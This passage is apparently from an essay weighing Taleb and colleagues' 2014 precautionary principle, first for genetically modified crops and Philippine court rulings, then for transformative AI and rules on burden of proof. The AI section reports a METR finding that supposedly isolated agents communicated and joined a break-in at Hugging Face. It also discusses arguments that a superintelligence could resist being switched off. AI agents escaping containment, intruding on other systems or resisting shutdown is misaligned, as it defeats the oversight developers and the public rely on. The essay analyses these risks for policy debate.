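Taleb and colleagues ask for near-certainty while rejecting most of the ways to reach it. They say that controlled experiments can't reproduce all the conditions a new organism will meet in a complex system, and that only a very long history without harm would count as evidence of safety. According to SEARCA, a regional agricultural research centre, the Filipino plant breeder Ricardo Lantican complained that no human activity can achieve full certainty of safety. Read and Burnham partly agree, since they fault the Rio Declaration for mentioning "full scientific certainty", but a demand for zero risk is about as hard to satisfy.

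In the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues believe that scientists can study the connections in a system to establish whether harm could spread, even when nobody can predict what the harm would be. A proposer could therefore still meet the burden by showing that the product will not spread, or by adding barriers to contain it. For example, a sterile plant in a closed greenhouse might qualify.

This route requires a lot of biology, which Taleb and colleagues tend to dismiss. They compare asking a biologist about the risk of modified crops to asking a carpenter about the odds at roulette. But the odds at roulette are known only if the wheel is fair, and a carpenter may be the right person to check that. We can use probability theory to work out what follows if a crop could cause ruin, but we need biology to find out how far pollen travels or whether a hybrid will survive in the wild.

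### Why crops, and not reactors or vaccines

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to modified crops because the crops can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the new genes from the old, and because a large part of the population eats the modified crops. By 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90 percent of American maize and 94 percent of soybeans. Planting a single crop over huge areas makes any mistake worse.

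Taleb and colleagues would not apply the precautionary principle to small-scale nuclear power, because researchers have studied its dangers extensively and the harm from an accident would be far from global. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much of it to use, but would apply the principle to nuclear power in large quantities. They make no such exception for modified crops, because a living thing can multiply from a small release.

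Their exemption for vaccines is harder to explain. If wide exposure is enough to make a risk systemic, as their argument about food suggests, then vaccines given to most of humanity pose a systemic risk. If the risk must also be able to spread, most vaccines are exempt, but the oral polio vaccine is not, because it contains a live, weakened virus that can pass between people and occasionally regains the ability to cause paralysis. Few people would conclude that the campaign against polio should have waited for near-certainty, since health workers could judge the danger from what they knew about that virus.

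Selective breeding is also exempt. Breeders make small changes and try them locally, so a bad variety tends to die out before it spreads. Engineers can move a gene from a fish to a tomato, and companies can then sell the result across continents within a few years. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, their reply to the biologist, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) say they object to skipping the gradual selection, not to human involvement as such. This is a better argument than one from naturalness, but it supports limiting how fast any new variety spreads, whatever method produced it.

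### What the biologists objected to

Charles asked which techniques the term "GMO" covers, and Taleb and colleagues replied that it means an organism whose genes someone has changed in a targeted way. They support this distinction with a 2004 ranking by the US National Academy of Sciences of how likely each technique is to have unintended genetic effects. Three of the top four are forms of genetic engineering. But the top-ranked technique is mutation breeding, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and the law generally does not treat its products as genetically modified. Using a bacterium to move a gene from a closely related species ranks below ordinary crossing of related species. Taleb and colleagues reply that the ranking may not hold for ecological effects. That is possible, but then the ranking gives their distinction little support.

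The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue criticizes the same weakness in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*. The Amflora potato is transgenic and the Super potato came from mutation breeding, yet both lack the same type of starch. Tagliabue asks why only one of them should frighten us. He also mentions the Lenape potato, which was conventionally bred and turned out to be highly toxic. He proposes assessing every new variety separately, however it was made. This would catch a toxic potato, but it might miss a danger that arises only when many farms adopt the same variety.

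Wayne Parrott, a crop scientist at the University of Georgia, disputes the catastrophe scenario, which he describes on the Parrott Lab website as a modified crop taking over the world's fields and a new disease then destroying it. He objects that no plant species grows everywhere, and that adapting a crop to a region takes many more genes than any documented gene flow could carry. He adds that most plant diseases are also confined to particular conditions, and that a conventional crop could in theory cause the same disaster. The 2014 paper supports his last point, since its example of the danger of monoculture is the nineteenth-century potato famine, which involved no genetic engineering.

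Parrott does not cover every way an ecosystem might fail, and Taleb and colleagues would say that nobody can. They cite evidence that modified genes have escaped from fields, but their rule requires severe damage as well as spread. A gene can spread widely and do little damage, and they describe no plausible path from an escaped crop gene to the collapse of the biosphere. Without one, the case for placing all modified crops in the fourth quadrant is weak.

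The evidence on ordinary safety is much better. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were riskier to eat than others. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, although resistant weeds and insects had become a serious problem for farmers. In ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), the public health specialist Nina Gloriani cites data from 2016 to 2025 showing no adverse health effects. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, but its account agrees with the committee's.

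Charles pointed out that nobody had reported harm to health from the process of genetic modification. In response, Taleb and colleagues listed several possible harms, including herbicide residues and insecticidal proteins in food, then insisted that their principle requires no evidence of harm. These possibilities are worth testing, but they are mostly questions of toxicity, which ordinary food regulation can handle.

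### Golden rice and the Philippine courts

Golden rice contains added beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency is the leading cause of childhood blindness, according to Context's *Why do environmentalists oppose genetically modified Golden Rice?* Taleb and colleagues argue that other remedies exist, such as adding the vitamin to food, and that using modified crops against hunger is like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. Activists in the Philippines told Mongabay (2023) that several local crops have more beta-carotene than the rice. These alternatives reduce the harm from delay only where children get them, and the deficiency still affects millions of Filipino children. In Bangladesh, Banglanews24 reported that an application from November 2017 was still pending six years later.

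The Philippine courts first applied the precautionary principle to a different crop, an eggplant with bacterial genes that make it toxic to an insect pest. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, sued to stop field trials. They argued that a 200-metre buffer could not contain the pollen, because honeybees fly up to four kilometres. ISAAA, one of the defendants, cited 14 years of safe consumption of similar crops, according to the Philippine Supreme Court's *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications vs. Greenpeace Southeast Asia* (2015). The court found uncertainty, possible serious harm and possible irreversible harm. It permanently banned the trials and suspended new applications for modified organisms until the government wrote new rules.

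Read and Burnham welcomed the decision as a landmark and noted that its defenders were citing the 2014 paper. But the court's three conditions are much looser than the paper's rule, because harm can be serious and irreversible without threatening a whole system with ruin. Stopping the trials also made the burden of proof harder to meet, because trials are one of the few ways to learn how a crop behaves outdoors. The developers had planned to chop, boil and bury the leftover plants, so nobody would have eaten them.

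In July 2016 the court reversed itself and held that the case was moot, because the trials had ended, the permits had expired and new regulations had replaced the old (Supreme Court of the Philippines, 2016). It did not rule on whether the eggplant was safe. It added that a decision on the merits would tend to hinder research.

Golden rice met a similar challenge after the government had approved it. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals stopped commercial growing of the rice and work on the eggplant until government agencies "submit proof of safety", as quoted by Rappler. The country's national science academy, NAST PHL, protested that the decision delayed overdue innovations. The developers appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025). In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc.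 By June MASIPAG was calling for its suspension, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

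## Applying the rule to transformative AI

Taleb and colleagues wrote the 2014 paper with crops in mind and did not discuss AI. Transformative AI is AI able to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether their rule covers it depends on how it fares under the paper's tests.

The paper mostly uses software as a positive example. Taleb and colleagues describe an effort to modernise air traffic control that cost between $3 billion and $6 billion and changed nothing, because nobody could evaluate the risks of switching over. They prefer the way the Internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps developed, through small changes that people tested in real use.

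### Taleb's remarks on AI

Since then Taleb has talked about AI mainly as an investment. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that he had warned the backer of a language-model start-up, who was counting on selling it later, that the deal was "a trap" (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, 2023). According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the rally in AI shares depended too heavily on a few firms and that software companies might go bankrupt. U.Today's *"Black Swan" Author Nassim Taleb Issues Crucial ChatGPT Warning* (2024) reports his warning about ChatGPT's reliability.

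According to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of another Bloomberg interview, Taleb said that a technology becomes a danger to its own creators. He was talking about firms such as Apple, which more or less founded the personal computer market and later came close to bankruptcy. The Real World Risk Institute's *Stephen Wolfram visits RWRI 18 (Summer Workshop)*, a video from a workshop Taleb is involved in, covers the risks of AI decision-making, but the speaker is Wolfram.

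None of these remarks is a claim about ruin, so they don't put Taleb on either side of the argument over AI catastrophe, but others can still apply his tests.

### Could a failure spread, and could anyone undo it?

Taleb told Ferriss that if he drowned in a swimming pool, his neighbour's chance of drowning would not change, but if he died of COVID, his neighbour's chance of dying of it would rise. A chatbot's wrong answer about one patient's pills seems as contained as the drowning. But many people use copies of the same model, so a fault in the model is in every copy. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can also reach machines other than their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated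 with one another and joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers' attempts to contain failures evidently do not always work, although a break-in at one company falls far short of ruin.

Most software failures are reversible. A company can withdraw a faulty model and go back to the previous version, whereas nobody can retrieve pollen that has spread to a wild field. Reversal is harder once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone may have kept a copy. It would be impossible if a system could stop people from switching it off, or had helped someone start a pandemic that killed nearly everyone.

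Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in the magazine Nautilus in 2023 that nobody could unplug a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, because it would exist in many copies and anticipate every attempt. They assume the system would have these abilities, so they describe a path to ruin without showing that it is likely. But Taleb and colleagues described no such path for genetically modified crops, so in that respect AI is a better candidate for their rule.

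### Tinkering, or one design copied everywhere?

AI development can look like the tinkering that the 2014 paper recommends. Companies release new versions often, users find the faults, and the companies fix them before the next release.

Transformative AI can also look like the potato monoculture the paper warns about. A few firms each train a very large model, and huge numbers of people use the same one. Taleb and colleagues note that selection can weed out bad varieties only if changes arrive slowly enough, but an AI company can release a new model to all its users in a day. Releasing it in small steps helps only if the faults of one version are found before the next arrives, and if a small change in the product is also a small change in what the system can do.

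Competition between several different models would protect against a fault peculiar to one of them. Taleb told Ferriss something similar about nuclear power, that ten small reactors are much safer than one big one because each accident would be small and they are unlikely to blow up together. The comparison fails if any single model could cause ruin. If ten models each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.6 percent.

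The tests therefore give different results for different kinds of AI. Taleb told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, that in doubtful cases we should assume fat tails unless we understand the process well enough to rule them out. Biology rules out a person five kilometres tall, but nothing comparable limits a price or a contagion. A program that only reads X-rays has similar limits. Such limits are much harder to state for a system that can write software, run copies of itself and operate other computers.

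Taleb also told Ferriss that a risk has thin tails if someone can insure it. A hospital can insure itself against wrong diagnoses by its software, but nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction. The test is crude, because insurers also refuse to cover harmless things when they lack data. Still, it too separates everyday uses of AI from the systems that might belong in the fourth quadrant, where harm is systemic and tails are fat.

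### The case for making developers prove safety

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that when one kind of error is far worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. If AI threatens everyone, wrongly dismissing the threat could kill eight billion people, so Price wants those who dismiss it to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who warn of it. As a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk, he suggests the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

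Price also gives a reason to distrust a developer's own estimate. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price places the burden on people who want to stop discussing the danger. Someone could take the danger very seriously and still decide that building the technology was worth it. Hunt and Yampolskiy go further. They want companies to show that their AI products are safe before releasing them, and they call for a pause in the meantime. GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* attributes a related view to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks the risk is so grave that precaution should guide policy even while the risk remains uncertain.

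Hunt and Yampolskiy also believe that no company could ever meet the burden of proof for an AI that improves itself. To control such a system, they argue, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and check both the explanations and the predictions, which would take an intelligence equal to its own. This argument is too hasty, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without foreseeing each step. A weak chess player, for example, cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. If Hunt and Yampolskiy are right, though, putting the burden on developers amounts to a permanent ban, since no evidence would be enough.

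In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The consensus requirement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, but the statement sets no level of acceptable risk. No amount of safety evidence could by itself meet the requirement for public support.

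Proposals for safety cases are more detailed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Some regulators already require one for nuclear plants. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that the risk is below a set threshold. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Krueger and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make: that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted even though it could do great harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

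The argument from weakness is the easiest to check, but it stops working as systems improve. It has a precedent in the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Before the test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it was produced. Their written report, a year after the test, still recommended further work.

An argument of this sort would be needed because testing alone cannot meet the standard Price suggests. By the 3/n rule, showing that a risk is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure, and every trial would have to be a fair test of the danger. For AI that can help design weapons or get around its controls, nobody yet has a theory as good as the one the physicists had for the atmosphere.

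A promise to provide such evidence is also worth little if a company can break it without consequences. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, many American AI companies voluntarily assured the Biden administration in 2023 that they would act with precaution, but those assurances "have largely melted away".

### What waiting would cost

Taleb's favourite illustration of precaution, as he told it to Ferriss, is a traveller who hears that the airline is uncertain about the pilot's skills, refuses to board and takes another plane. The story works because the trip can wait. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent even 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 preventable deaths, and the people who died would not benefit when the technology arrived.

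The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argued in 2025 that AI could also protect humanity from other catastrophes. This argument is harder to answer with the 2014 rule, because it implies a risk of ruin whether or not AI is developed. Taleb reasoned this way about COVID vaccines. "You're comparing two risks", he told Ferriss, and he worried far more about the pandemic than about the vaccine.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of human extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 percent a year, and that advanced AI would halve it. Over a century, the chance of surviving those other causes would be 90.5 percent without AI and 95.1 percent with it. Building AI would then improve our chances of surviving the century as long as the risk of extinction from AI itself was below about 4.9 percent.

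The same numbers give much less support to building it quickly. A ten-year delay would lower the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point, because the other risks are small in any one decade. If ten years of safety work could cut the danger from AI by more than that, waiting would be safer. So the argument that AI would protect us is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one, unless the other dangers are large and close.

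Taleb told Ferriss that he also accepted the vaccine because about a billion people had already received it. A disease that takes ten years to appear on average will appear in a few people within months, so in a group that large, such a harm would have shown up early. Mass use of chatbots can likewise reveal slow harms to users, but it cannot show that the next model is safe, because that model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

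### When nobody can state the odds

These comparisons need probabilities, but Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that there is no sensible figure or even range for the probability of AI catastrophe. Grossi starts from a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. In the model, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards holds: technical obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals are harmless, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. To represent complete ignorance, Grossi gives each safeguard an even chance of working if the ones before it fail, and then varies the assumptions.

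| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four safeguards, each with an even chance | 6.25% |
| Half the ways of overseeing AI need AI whose goals are harmless | 9.4% |
| A third of them need that, and another third need a successful ban | 10.4% |
| Four safeguards, plus one nobody has thought of | 3.1% |
| Four safeguards, plus four nobody has thought of | 0.4% |

The highest figure is more than 25 times the lowest, and no fact about AI explains the difference. All five are far above the aviation standard, but that means little, because twenty unknown safeguards would bring the figure below 1 in 10 million. With so little evidence, the outcome depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

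People who want to go ahead sometimes treat this ignorance as reassuring. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls that the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw an enormous alien ship approaching, we would have no idea what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that we had nothing to worry about. Taleb and colleagues reason the same way about climate models. This argument shows that ignorance does not rule out danger, but it does not show that AI is dangerous.

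Alexander has also answered the argument that people have always feared new things, such as coffee, and been wrong. He replies that earlier false alarms do not refute a later warning. They would be some evidence against it if we had a full list of warnings and knew how many came true, but we have only a handful of amusing examples. The 2014 paper's table has a similar defect, because it lists only harmful treatments, eighteen of them, and so cannot show how often treatments cause harm. A list of extinction warnings could never include one that came true, because nobody would survive to compile it.

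Another way to dismiss the danger is to call it speculative. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi says this about the claim that machines will soon build machines smarter than us, because nobody can say exactly what operations this would require. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that by her standard every invention would have been too speculative to prepare for until somebody had made it. He quotes a passage from Taleb's *The Black Swan* in which a Stone Age thinker who can predict the wheel already knows how to build one.

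Precaution still needs some limit on speculation. Taleb and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would require us to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They answer that the monster could harm only people at Loch Ness, so it does not matter. That answer would not rule out an imaginary monster that could destroy the world. Transformative AI differs from such inventions because companies are trying to build it and researchers in the field, including Bengio, have given reasons for concern.

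### Not building, barriers and technical remedies

*Via negativa* favors removing a danger over adding a remedy, and Taleb and colleagues also prefer barriers that keep a failure local. Under these principles, it is better not to build the most dangerous AI systems, or to keep them off networks and away from critical equipment, than to train them to behave well or use other AI to watch them.

Hunt and Yampolskiy take this view of OpenAI's 2023 plan to spend a fifth of its computing power on making superintelligence safe. They would have supported the company if it had stopped building larger models and spent all its computing power on the safety of limited ones. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues for the full claim in its title. It relies on the same work by Yampolskiy, so it adds no independent support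 for the view that control is impossible.

The best argument for the ranking is that a remedy can hide the problem. Training that removes bad behaviour from every test may make people trust a system in situations the tests did not cover, whereas not building the system avoids that risk.

But a worldwide decision not to build is hardly a simple removal, because governments would have to build a large system to monitor computer chips and data centres and punish those who cheated. Grossi also warns that a failed ban could leave us worse off. He suggests that fear of nuclear accidents cut research funding and so left the world with older, less safe reactors. A ban on AI could likewise hold back research on oversight until somebody built a powerful system anyway. The nuclear comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that abstaining can also have hidden side effects, which *via negativa* tends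 to leave out.

Barriers have fewer of these drawbacks. They do not require every country to agree, and they leave room for the local trial and error that Taleb and colleagues value. How much they help depends on whether they would hold against a system trying to get past them.

### Who bears the burden in two American proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason reported that November, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Under the bill as described, the government would need to show that a system had a forbidden trait, but not that it was dangerous. The bill had not become law by early December. Casar has called a narrower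 ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

A draft bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would nearly reverse this burden of proof. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

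Requiring the government to persuade a court protects companies from officials who act on a hunch. But the word "imminent" makes the government's burden very heavy when evidence of the danger may come too late. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within the next ten years, its risk would be 10,000 times the aviation standard, yet the government would probably lose because the catastrophe would not be imminent. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a model with a forbidden trait would be illegal even if its risk were one in a billion. A law based on safety cases could stop the riskier model and allow the safer one if the safer model's developer could show how small the risk was.
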